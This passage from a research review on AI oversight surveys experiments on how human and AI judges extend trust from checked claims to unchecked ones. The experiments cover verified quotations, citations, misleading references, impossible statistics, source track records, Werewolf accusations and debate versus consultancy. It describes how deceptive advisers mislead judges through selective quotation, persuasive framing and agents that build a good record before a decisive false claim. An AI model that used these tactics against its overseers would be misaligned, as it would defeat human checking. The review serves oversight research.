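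The number of clean checks needed also grows with the time a missed error wastes. It was 352 in Lijo's earlier example, where a missed error wastes ten hours. If a missed error wasted 1,000 hours, as a mistaken health policy easily could, the same formula gives about 36,000.

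## What readers infer when part of an answer has been verified

Some sentences in an answer may have a tick, a quotation or a link to a source, while the rest have nothing. Suppose software had confirmed the twelve checkable claims in the answer the health official received, and printed a tick beside each. The official might then trust the other eight claims more, even though the software had not checked them. The official might also read too much into the ticks, since each one shows only that a claim passed whatever test the software ran.

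### What a quotation checker tests

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI advisers argue about science-fiction stories, in debates and in consultancies, before human and language-model judges who could not see the stories. Advisers put their quotations between tags, and a program marked each quotation as verified if its words exactly matched the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and as unverified otherwise. The program left everything outside the tags unmarked. The researchers told the judges to trust only verified quotations.

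An invented example shows how little a verified mark guarantees. Suppose a story contains these sentences:

*Mara had never liked Tomas. At nine she locked the airlock, thinking that everyone was aboard. Tomas was still outside.*

The question is whether Mara meant to kill Tomas. An adviser who has to argue that she did writes:

*Mara "had never liked Tomas". That night "she locked the airlock", knowing that he was outside. She meant to kill him.*

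The program marks both quotations as verified, although the second stops just before the words that refute the argument. The clause "knowing that he was outside" is false, but the program does not check it because it is not a quotation. Even without that clause, the conclusion would not follow, because disliking someone and locking a door do not prove murder. If an honest opponent misremembers one word and quotes "believing that everyone was aboard", the program marks a true statement as unverified.

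Selective quotation was a common problem in the real experiment. Khan and colleagues read all 161 wrong verdicts among the human judges' 953. In 74% of the wrong verdicts in consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. These consultants often quoted passages that seemed to support their case and avoided those that would have refuted it. A judge who asks for contrary evidence and gets none cannot tell whether the consultant is hiding it or none exists. In a debate, the opponent can supply the missing passage, but in 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations.

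Khan and colleagues also compared advisers who could only quote, only argue in their own words, or do both. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was most accurate when advisers could only quote, less accurate when they could do both, and least accurate when they could only argue. Verified quotations therefore helped, but adding unverified text reduced the benefit because it gave advisers with the wrong answer more room to persuade.

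That harm could have come from trust in the verified quotations spreading to the text around them, but the same text might have been just as persuasive on its own. To find out, an experimenter would have to show judges identical unmarked sentences, with and without verified quotations beside them, and compare how often the judges believed the false ones. The language-model judges also sometimes gave weight to quotations marked as unverified, despite their instructions.

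### Supported but false

Two years earlier, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) had described the limits of quotation. It presented GopherCite, a DeepMind model that backs its answers with passages from web pages. While GopherCite is quoting, the software restricts it to text that appears on the page, so it cannot invent a quotation. Human raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

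At its best, GopherCite gave plausible, supported answers to 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers, raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported. When raters saw the same answers without the quotations and compared them with lists of correct and incorrect answers, they judged only 22.4% truthful. So at least 36.9% of the answers were plausible and supported but false. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan.

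Comments from the raters suggest that they knew such answers were not literally true but rated them as supported anyway. This is still a problem if the ratings are used to train the model, as they were here, because training then rewards answers for having a matching quotation. Menick and colleagues point out that the format favours some false answers. Few web pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model has little to quote if it gives that correct answer.

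They also warned about cherry-picking. A quotation from one study can look convincing to a reader who does not know that several others failed to replicate it. They suggested having an opposing AI look for quotations against the claim, as in debate. Some true claims have no short quotation to support them. To show that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a model would have to check every president's occupations.

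### What a missing mark suggests

Readers can also draw conclusions from the absence of a mark. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied warnings on false news headlines. Fact-checkers can examine only some headlines, so one without a warning may be true or may just not have been checked yet. The *implied truth effect* occurs when warnings on some headlines make people believe the unmarked ones more.

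Some increase in belief is reasonable. If a reader thinks that a headline is true with probability *p*, and that fact-checkers examine a share *c* of all headlines and never make mistakes, the probability that an unmarked headline is true is

*p / (1 − c(1 − p))*

If half of all headlines are true, and fact-checkers examine half of all headlines and label only the false ones, an unlabelled headline has a 67% chance of being true. That chance returns to 50% if they also label the true headlines they examine, because an unlabelled headline is then one that nobody has examined.

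In the first experiment, 5,271 people judged 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw a warning on six of the false headlines saying that fact-checkers disputed the story. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warnings lowered the perceived accuracy of those headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. The perceived accuracy of unmarked headlines rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false ones and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. These increases are small, but about a third as large as the drop caused by the warnings. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing warning meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

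The second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. When three quarters of the false headlines had a bold red "FALSE" stamp, people would consider sharing 36.2% of the unmarked false ones, compared with 29.8% when no headlines had stamps. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on three quarters of the true headlines. In that group the implied truth effect reversed slightly, and people were less willing to share unmarked headlines than those who saw no stamps.

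Neither experiment shows that people overreacted. In the first, 12 of the 18 unmarked headlines were true, compared with half of all the headlines, so readers had good reason to trust unmarked headlines more. Some false headlines also gained trust because they were unmarked too. By the definition used for AI oversight, that part of the effect is justified trust transfer, not leak.

The analogy to AI answers is closest for tools that flag only errors, such as one that underlines sentences its sources contradict. A reader may assume that a sentence without underlining passed the check, when the tool may have found nothing to compare it with. Ticks and citations mark supported claims instead. If readers treat them like the "TRUE" stamps, they should become more cautious about unmarked claims.

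Readers would often be right to be more cautious about the sentences a verification tool leaves unticked. Suppose 80 of every 100 sentences in a system's answers are true, and a tool ticks 60% of the true ones and none of the false ones. It ticks 48 sentences and leaves 32 true and 20 false ones unticked. Only about 62% of the unticked sentences are true, compared with the 80% a reader should have expected before seeing any ticks.

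The headlines came from many outlets, so a stamp on one was little evidence about the next, but every sentence of an AI answer comes from the same system. A reader who does not know how good the system is could reasonably take many ticks as a sign of competence and trust the rest of the answer more. Pennycook and colleagues also explained the stamps to participants in the second experiment, while an AI product may never tell its users what an unmarked sentence means. Their results therefore do not predict whether ticks on some sentences of an AI answer raise or lower belief in the others.

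### Citations that few people looked at

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people type in ten questions of their own and rate how much they trusted ChatGPT's answers, which were at most three sentences long. Each participant saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. For some participants, the citations pointed to web pages that a search engine had found for that answer. For others, the researchers used web addresses from earlier participants' questions, so the citations were unrelated to the answer.

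People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though they trusted answers with valid citations more than those with random ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The search for citations came after ChatGPT had written its answer, so the citations could not have made the answer more accurate. Participants could not have known this, and might reasonably have assumed that the system had used the sources it cited.

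The citations appeared as numbers, and participants saw a web address only if they moved the mouse over a number. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%), and presumably opened a source for even fewer. Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 checked at least one.

Random and valid citations looked the same until someone checked them, so the difference in trust probably came from the minority who did. Some of them may have found one irrelevant address and then trusted later answers less. Ding and colleagues also found that people gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. They may have disliked what they saw, or they may have checked the answers they already doubted.

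The study measured how citations affect trust in the answer they are attached to. It did not measure trust in uncited sentences next to cited ones or record whether the answers were true, so it cannot show how far trust spread within an answer or how much of that spread was unwarranted.

### AI judges that follow a matching reference

AI judges can also give a genuine quotation more weight than it deserves. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that check the actions of AI agents. For example, an agent booking a rental car must fill in the car's ID number, and the judge scores how likely that number is to be right. The judge usually sees only a shortened history of the agent's actions.

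In one test, the researchers took 59 wrong values that appeared in the full history but not in the part shown to the judge, then gave the judge the passages containing each value. For instance, the ID of the wrong car might come with a real search result that lists that car. The passages were genuine, but the researchers had found them by searching for the proposed value, so the passages would have seemed to support any value. They raised the average scores of all four judges by between 14 and 39 points out of 100. Three judges then accepted between 28 and 49 of the 59 wrong values, while the fourth and largest, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted only two.

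Ma and colleagues also gave judges a note that named the correct value, then changed only that value to a wrong one. On the two benchmarks where the wrong values came from real models' mistakes, judges became 15 to 57 percentage points less likely to accept the correct value and 20 to 58 points more likely to accept the wrong one.

The same habit can be useful if the reference is sound. Judges became much more accurate when a separate model read the full history and wrote down the expected value without seeing the agent's proposal. On a test that hid the source of the correct value, the chance that a judge scored a correct value above a wrong one rose from less than 50% to more than 98%. A reference is thus much safer if its writer does not know which answer it will be used to support, whereas an adviser quoting from a story always knows.

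The study shows that judges accept poor evidence for a claim. It does not show that good evidence for one claim makes them believe another, because each reference concerned the value that the judge was scoring. An experimenter could test for this kind of trust transfer by supplying a sound reference for the pick-up date and checking whether judges became more likely to accept a wrong car ID in the same booking. Ma and colleagues did not test any of the leading general-purpose models, and the largest judge's resistance to the misleading passages suggests that stronger models might do better.

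### Impossible statistics

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether language models check the numbers that make a source look rigorous. Six models read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure, and gave their own estimate. One of the sources, an analyst, sometimes described a sensible method and sometimes added statistics, which were either valid or impossible. In one case, the analyst reported a customer retention rate of 75% from a sample of 2,400, with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, but a sample of that size gives an interval of about 3.5 points.

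Pradhan and Goley measured how far each model's estimate moved from the other sources' average towards the analyst's figure. When only the analyst disagreed, valid statistics moved the estimate further than a description of the method did, and impossible statistics produced about 74% as much extra movement. In one run, the other sources put retention at about 82% and the analyst put it at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's response described the interval as suspiciously narrow, but its estimate was still 52% to 55%.

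The models could often find the flaw when they reviewed the analyst's claim alone, but this depended on the subject. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.5. Its last three columns show the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the model's estimate. If all four had equal influence, the analyst's share would be 25%.

| Subject | Found the flaw when reviewing the claim alone | Influence with no statistics | Influence with valid statistics | Influence with impossible statistics |
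|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Returns on advertising | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Disease prevalence | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

Opus gave the analyst no extra credit for the impossible statistics on customer retention, where the flaw was easiest to see, and Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave almost none. The models rarely found the advertising flaw even when they were looking for it, so it is unsurprising that they missed it in the chat. Disease prevalence provides the best evidence that models fail to use an ability they have. Five of the six usually found that flaw in a review, yet all six gave the analyst more influence when the statistic was impossible than when it was valid.

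The result also depends on what the models are asked. When Pradhan and Goley asked them which source they would rely on most, adding impossible statistics to a sensible method made four of the six models more likely to choose the analyst. Opus's rate of choosing the analyst fell from 97% to 84%, and Sonnet's fell slightly.

Telling the models exactly which statistical checks to run helped some of them, but it also reduced reliance on valid statistics. On a scale where 1 means adopting the analyst's figure outright, Opus's reliance on the analyst fell by 0.39 when the statistics were impossible and by 0.18 when they were valid. Pradhan and Goley describe the overall result as blanket scepticism, though Opus did penalise the impossible statistics more. An overseer who gave such an instruction would also need to know in advance what kind of error to expect.

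These statistics were part of the claim the models were judging, and the models could have checked them. The experiment therefore shows that models can accept the appearance of rigour in place of a check, but it does not test whether trust spreads from one claim to another. To test that, the experiment would need an analyst who supports one estimate with sound statistics and then offers a second estimate that the models cannot check.

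## Whether AI judges carry a source's record over to new claims

The third study in Ruijia Guan's *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* tests whether an AI judge's trust spreads from one kind of claim to another. Language models saw how often two people in a story had been right about things anyone there could check, then judged what the same people said about causes that nobody had established.

### Two forecasters in a river village

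The story is set in Harrow, a fictional village where Oren and Teo make yes-or-no forecasts about the river each week, such as whether the ford will be too deep to cross on foot. A log lists each forecast from the past twenty weeks next to what happened. One man was right in 18 weeks and the other in 10, which is no better than tossing a coin. Guan varied which name went with the better record.

The model then reads about a local event, such as a fever that comes every summer, along with one explanation for it. The explanation is either natural (the fever starts in the goat pens) or spiritual (the spirits of the burial ground send it). The better forecaster endorses it in some prompts, the worse forecaster in others, and nobody in the rest. The model rates how likely the explanation is to be true on a scale from 0 to 100. The study used eight such events and never revealed the real causes.

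Guan measures how much the record matters with the *source contrast*:

*source contrast = belief when the stronger informant endorses a claim − belief when the weaker informant endorses it*

If a model rates the goat-pen explanation at 60 when the better forecaster endorses it and at 40 when the worse one does, the contrast is 20 points. The table gives the average contrasts for six models. The first column of numbers shows how likely the models rated the spiritual explanations when nobody endorsed them.

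| Model | Belief in unendorsed spiritual causes | Contrast, new river forecasts | Contrast, natural causes | Contrast, spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.0 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

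All six models used a source's record to judge its new forecasts. For a forecast that seemed equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, taking both records at face value would give a contrast of 40 points, and allowing for luck over only twenty weeks would reduce it to about 36. Five models also applied the record to claims about natural causes, with contrasts of 18 to 30 points, but gave it almost no weight on claims about spiritual causes. The sixth, Llama, barely used the record for anything except new forecasts.

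The five models extended the forecasters' record to claims unrelated to river levels. The eight natural explanations concern things like undersized sheep, a cracked bell and hens that stopped laying, but GPT-5 and DeepSeek favored the better forecaster about as much on these as on claims about next week's river. In a further run, Guan tested eleven other claims about the river, such as whether the ford was deeper before the village had a bridge. The same five models showed contrasts of 12.8 to 25.1 points. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, these were smaller than the contrasts on the eight natural explanations. The comparison is rough because starting beliefs differed between the sets of claims, but it suggests that the models treated the log as evidence about natural facts in general, largely regardless of whether a claim concerned the river.

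An AI system could exploit a judge that carries a source's record over to new claims. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how AI agents could delegate tasks to one another, points out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. It proposes replacing a single reputation score with separate credentials for different contexts. This would help only if the judge took the context into account.

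### Why the spiritual claims barely moved

The contrasts on spiritual causes may be small because the models treated a river forecaster's record as irrelevant to spirits, or because they rated the spiritual explanations so unlikely that no endorsement could have raised them far. For example, if endorsement by the better forecaster rather than the worse one triples a claim's odds, a claim at 50% rises to 75%, a contrast of 25 points, but a claim at 4% rises only to 11%, a contrast of 7 points.

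When Guan rescaled the ratings to log-odds, which largely corrects for this, the natural contrast was still larger in all six models. In another version, Guan told each model that it had lived in Harrow all its life and that everyone there knew the spirits were real, which made the spiritual explanations much more plausible.

| Model | Belief in unendorsed natural causes | Belief in unendorsed spiritual causes | Contrast, natural causes | Contrast, spiritual causes |
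|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.9 | 29.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.5 | 45.1 | 26.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | 42.9 | 31.6 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.9 | 62.2 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 35.2 | 26.1 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.7 | 62.8 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5 still gave the record far more weight on natural causes, even though their estimates for spiritual causes now had plenty of room to rise. DeepSeek showed a smaller gap in the same direction, so these four apparently did consider the record less relevant to spirits. In Qwen the gap vanished, so its earlier result was probably due to the low starting point. The evidence is weaker than in the main experiment because every model except Sonnet answered each prompt only once. The models may also have been playing the part of a believing villager rather than reasoning about a world with spirits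 in it.

### How the forecaster explains the record

In some prompts, the better forecaster also said that he made his predictions by reading a marked post in the water every morning. In others, he said that a river spirit gave them to him. The log was identical in both cases, and the models had no evidence of his method beyond what he said.

When the forecaster credited the spirit instead of the post, the contrast on natural causes fell by 5 to 18 points in every model. GPT-5 ended up trusting the better forecaster slightly less than the worse one. Crediting the spirit did not make him an authority on spiritual causes either, since that contrast fell in five models and rose by only 1.1 points in the sixth. In the version where spirits are real, however, Sonnet's contrast on spiritual causes was 3.0 points when the forecaster credited the post and 14.4 when he credited the spirit.

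Even when the prompt explained that the source read a post each morning, some models carried the record over less than when the prompt gave no explanation. The contrast on natural causes fell from 20.2 to 11.5 points in GPT-5 and from 30.3 to 23.2 in DeepSeek. This is reasonable, because someone who reads a post each morning may know nothing about sheep. In Qwen, however, the contrast rose from 18.2 to 26.0.

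AI judges can therefore carry a source's record over to claims they cannot check, and how far they do so depends partly on what they think the record is evidence of. In AI oversight, the system under review often supplies that information itself. If the system states that it reached its genetic conclusions by the same method as its statistics, the judge has a reason to extend the record to those conclusions, even if that statement is false.

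Because the task has no true answer, nobody can say how many of the 18 to 30 points reflect an unjustified transfer of trust. A villager who observes the river carefully may well observe livestock carefully too, in which case some transfer is justified.

### Children and accurate speakers

Developmental psychologists have long used experiments of this kind with children. *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity* describes one by Koenig and colleagues (2004), in which one speaker named familiar objects correctly and another named them wrongly. One speaker then called an object the children had never seen a "mido", and the other called it a "toma". The children consistently chose the accurate speaker's word. They could check the names of the familiar objects but not of the new one, so they extended trust from checkable claims to an uncheckable one. As in Harrow, the new claims had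 no independent right answer, because the experimenters had made up the words.

Research that Guan reviews found that children expect a specialist's knowledge to be limited to their field, and that they generalise more widely from incompetence than from expertise. Children also prefer people who were accurate on their own to people who needed help. The models' response to the river spirit resembles this preference, since they also discounted success achieved by a method they judged to be wrong.

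It is less clear whether children reason about reliability at all. *Knowing How You Know* found that toddlers learned new words from a speaker who had named known objects correctly but not from one who had named them wrongly. It notes that simple association could produce the same result without the toddlers judging the speaker untrustworthy. Other cues, such as confidence, also compete with accuracy. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* (Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch, 2014) had 96 four- and five-year-olds choose between a confident speaker and a hesitant one who had been right before. The older children were more likely to favour the accurate speaker.

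Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026) point out in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* that tracking a source's accuracy requires a record of its past claims and some independent knowledge of the truth. They suggest that children who lack these go by how much information a person offers instead. In a study of 225 children aged 4 to 11, even the youngest preferred a speaker who said "a dibleur is a bird" to one who said "a dibleur is a dibleur", although they had no evidence that the first was right. An adult who reads a very detailed account of what a drug does inside living brain cells could make the same mistake.

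### Experiments with a known right amount of trust

Two experiments, unlike the village, have a formula for how much a judge should trust a source. In both, the source's record of accuracy covers the same kind of claim the model has to judge, so they test how models use a record but not how far models extend it to other kinds of claims.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave small models four-choice questions along with a hint from a predictor of stated accuracy. Suppose the predictor is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random. By Bayes' rule, the hint should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by

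*3r / (1 − r)*

At 25% accuracy, which is chance, this equals 1 and the hint should have no effect. Below chance, the hint should make the suggested answer less likely. Yet two models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, moved towards it even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as zero.

Both models also responded too weakly to differences in accuracy. Raising a source's accuracy from 5% to 95% should make its hint's effect on the odds about 360 times larger, but the effect grew on average only 4.3 times in Qwen and 1.5 times in Gemma. Both models moved away from an answer when a professor said it was wrong, so they could use negative information when it was stated directly. But they failed to infer that a bad record makes a hint worthless. Guo and colleagues tested only small models because each question needed hundreds of separate answers, and larger models may do better.

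Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, tested newer and larger models. A model had to judge whether a chip came from an urn of mostly red chips or one of mostly blue. It saw one chip, and a simulated reporter then announced the colour of another chip, which the model could not see. The reporter told the truth 80% of the time, but the model had to estimate this reliability itself.

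How much a report should change a judge's belief depends on how often the reporter is right. Suppose a chip is drawn from one of two equally likely urns, a red urn in which 70% of the chips are red and a blue urn in which 70% are blue. Seeing that the chip is red should raise belief in the red urn from 50% to 70%. If the judge only hears that it is red from a reporter who is right 80% of the time, belief should rise to 62%, because 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. If the reporter is right half the time, belief should stay at 50%.

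Many models put the reporter's reliability at exactly one half and so discarded the report. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in 73% of sessions and Claude Opus 5 never did. Their most common explanation was that they had no track record for the reporter. The rate also depended on how the prompt described the reporter. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller OpenAI model, discarded 46% of reports from people described as Black and 9% of reports from people described as white.

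A track record reduced the gap in trust between Black and white reporters. In a twelve-round version, the researchers scored each reliability estimate and showed the model after every round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the gap between reporters with identical records was below 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 in four of five configurations. When Luna, at low reasoning effort, knew that its estimates would be scored but never learned whether a report was true, it kept its reliability estimate at one half for all twelve rounds and so ignored true reports as well as false ones.

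AI agents also act on each other's records. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) used a repeated puzzle game in which agents could pay a coin to check a partner's answer, or skip the check and risk a fatal mistake. They checked partners with a perfect record far less than partners with no history, and cited the record as their reason. A single early failure largely prevented this drop in checking.

### Trusted accusers in Werewolf

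In the game Werewolf, each player is secretly on the side of the villagers or the wolves, and the players argue about who the wolves are. For *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models play 200 seven-player games and picked out 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another. They then showed 40 open-weight model configurations what a player on the village side would see. Before each message, the model rated the accuser and the target from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf). After the message, it reported how far its beliefs had shifted, also from −3 to +3.

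| How the model saw the accuser beforehand | Shift against the target, accuser a villager | Shift against the target, accuser on the wolves' side |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Neutral | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Distrusted | 0.33 | 0.14 |

Once a model trusted the accuser, the accusation changed its view by the same amount whether the accuser was an honest villager or a wolf. In both cases, the models also became about half a point more confident that the trusted accuser was a villager. An unverified accusation therefore increased trust in the accuser, which could make the accuser's next accusation more persuasive.

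The equal shifts do not clearly show gullibility. A perfect reasoner who trusted two players equally and heard equally convincing accusations from them would also change its beliefs equally, because it could not tell which of them was lying. Any mistake would be in trusting the wolf or in giving a trusted player's word too much weight, and these figures measure neither. The figures also group messages by the accuser's side rather than by whether the accusation was true, and a wolf's accusation may be true because it can accuse another wolf.

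The study measures trust by the model's own belief about the accuser, formed from the conversation so far, rather than by a verified record like the log in Harrow. The results therefore show that AI judges give more weight to speakers they already trust, but not that a good record on checked claims produced that trust. Yang and colleagues also showed each model its earlier ratings before asking for the shift, which may have anchored its answers.

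Larger models did better with accusers they distrusted. In models with at least 30 billion parameters, an accusation from a distrusted wolf lowered suspicion of the target by 0.12 points. But an accusation from a trusted wolf raised it by a full point, compared with 0.72 points in the smallest models.

### Training models to use a record

Developers can also train a model to rely on records, which shows both how transfer helps and how it fails. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models a question, other AI agents' answers to it, and the same agents' answers to five earlier questions. The simplest version had two agents, one always right and the other always wrong.

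Small models given ordinary training, which rewarded only correct final answers, learned to combine the agents' answers but barely learned to use the agents' histories. The researchers showed this with a flip test, in which the agent who had always been right gave a wrong answer and the other gave the right one. A model that relied on the histories should have done much worse on this test, but in eight comparisons accuracy changed by between −10.8 and +8.2 percentage points.

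Zhou and colleagues then split the task in two. The model first wrote a short profile of each agent from the history alone, then received the new question and answers along with those profiles. The researchers also rewarded the model directly for naming the reliable agent. When the agents showed their reasoning, these changes raised a small model's accuracy from 86.5% to 100% on both mathematics and coding questions.

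Larger models benefited from the two-step procedure without any training. In one test, Gemini 3 Flash saw only the final answers of one honest agent and three that deliberately gave wrong answers. Its accuracy on general-knowledge questions was 84.4% without the history and 97.8% with the two-step procedure. But in the flip test, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy with the procedure dropped by more than 40%. The procedure had made the model use the record, so it accepted the wrong answer from the agent with the good record.

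The flip test imitates the most dangerous kind of source for an overseer, one that is right about everything in its record and wrong on the claim that matters. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the risk that models will rely too much on agents who later fail or become compromised. In their experiments, the earlier questions came from the same collections as the new ones, so a good record was strong evidence except when the researchers deliberately reversed it. A model trained this way gets no practice at noticing when a new claim is too different from the earlier ones for the record to count.

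### Labels in place of records

Most sources reach an AI judge with a name but no record of past successes, and the name alone can sway the judge. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave twelve models pairs of items with equivalent content and different source labels. Models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health, but 19% when it was computer vision. This is a fairly sensible judgment of relevance, and much finer than the one the models made in Harrow. The models may have learned from their training data what a famous journal publishes, but that data contained nothing about what Oren knows about sheep.

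Labeling a source as a human or an algorithm can also distort how a judge reads its record. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, showed eight models ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the outcomes. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and each was the better predictor in half the trials. A judge that followed the records would have bet on each equally often. When the task was to predict students' performance, the models bet on the algorithm 69.9% of the time. Yet when asked directly, without any records, they rated human experts as more trustworthy. The main results date from mid-2024.

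Repetition can outweigh a source's credibility. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 open-weight models generally preferred information from invented government agencies to information from invented newspapers, and preferred either to information from individuals or social media users. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference, although the repetition added no evidence.

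Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, found that models discount claims from vague sources. The same sentence moved their estimates 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less when it began "Someone said that" than when the prompt presented it as something the model had learned. This held in 13 of 15 configurations, including ones with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The data don't show how large the discount should have been.

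Models barely distinguished reliable from unreliable real news outlets when revising their answers. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named outlet had given a different figure. How much a model changed its answer correlated at only 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. When the researchers asked models to rate each outlet first, the ratings were moderately accurate, correlating at 0.41 with expert-based scores. But the models did not fully act on their own ratings, which correlated at 0.46 with how much they changed their answers.

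Larger and newer models in that study were better at telling whether a claim would bring them closer to the truth, but no better at accounting for a source's reliability. It would therefore be risky to assume that the strongest current models weigh a source's record well. None of these experiments included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Of these experiments, only the village study tested whether a verified record carries over to a different kind of claim. Its OpenAI model was GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and its Anthropic models were from the Claude 4.5 generation.

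## What consultancy and debate experiments show

A judge in a consultancy or debate gives a verdict on one answer after hearing many smaller claims, and can check only some of them. Suppose a consultant tells the health official that the heart drug slows memory loss, and cites a trial in which patients on the drug did better on a memory test. The official finds the scores in the paper. The consultant also says that the two groups were alike at the start and that no other trial contradicts this one. The argument depends on both claims, but the official has no time to check either.

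An opponent could point out that the patients on the drug were on average six years younger, and name the table that shows it. This gives the official another explanation for the scores and a reason to doubt the consultant, who left it out. The official can now check in a minute a claim that would otherwise have taken too long. But opponents can make uncheckable claims too. If the opponent mentions an unpublished trial that found no benefit, the official has two advisers who disagree and no way to tell which is right.

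Researchers have compared consultancy and debate mainly by how often judges reach the right verdict. They have rarely varied how accurate an adviser had been earlier, so their experiments give only indirect evidence about whether trust spreads from checkable claims to uncheckable ones.

### Hidden stories and persuasive advisers

Michael and colleagues hired debaters from New York University's debate team to argue about stories that the judges could not read. Judges were more accurate in debates than in consultancies, and needed less information to decide. The human debaters were more skilled than the AI debaters in the same study, and their skill made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. Khan and colleagues note that the study found no benefit from debate when language models did the arguing. They also mention that the study attributed some errors to judges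 ending a debate or consultancy too early.

Khan and colleagues' own experiment used stronger AI advisers. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 60% of the time without help, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. To make the advisers more persuasive, the researchers had a model write several versions of each argument and kept the one a second model rated most convincing. An AI judge's accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive, but it fell as consultants became more persuasive and the judge agreed with them more often.

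Part of that fall is arithmetic. Let *R* be the share of right consultants the judge agrees with, and *W* the share of wrong ones. If consultants are right half the time, then

*accuracy = ½ + ½(R − W)*

The judge's overall agreement rate is the average of *R* and *W*. When that rate is above 50%, accuracy cannot exceed 150% minus the rate. A judge who agrees with 90% of consultants can therefore be right at most 60% of the time, whatever the reason for agreeing. Debate has no such ceiling, because the judge must always reject one of the two debaters.

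Extra persuasiveness also helped consultants more when they argued for wrong answers than for right ones, so the arithmetic is only part of the explanation. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for right answers, so they had more to gain from finding deceptive ways to defend wrong ones.

One category in the researchers' analysis of human errors looks like misplaced trust. Judges gave the wrong verdict in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In 14% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had gone along with the consultant although the consultant had offered no plausible evidence. Failing to get key evidence out of the consultant was far more common. The judges' excessive trust probably didn't come from a verified record, because the researchers gave them no feedback after the initial training, to stop them learning during the test.

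Debate also had a limit that matters for uncheckable claims. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent another version of the plot, and the judge would have no way to find out.

### Advisers that choose which answer to defend

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the adviser, and the judges were four models of different strength, including Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the experimenters assigned the answers that advisers argued for. Its advantage over judges answering alone was much smaller. It clearly helped when the adviser could read an article that the judge could not, except with the weakest judge. On the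 other tasks it made little difference or gave mixed results.

Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They also studied open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. As the consultant, Gemini chose correctly on 88% of the questions about an article hidden from the judge, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions, so a judge who always agreed with it would be wrong on the rest.

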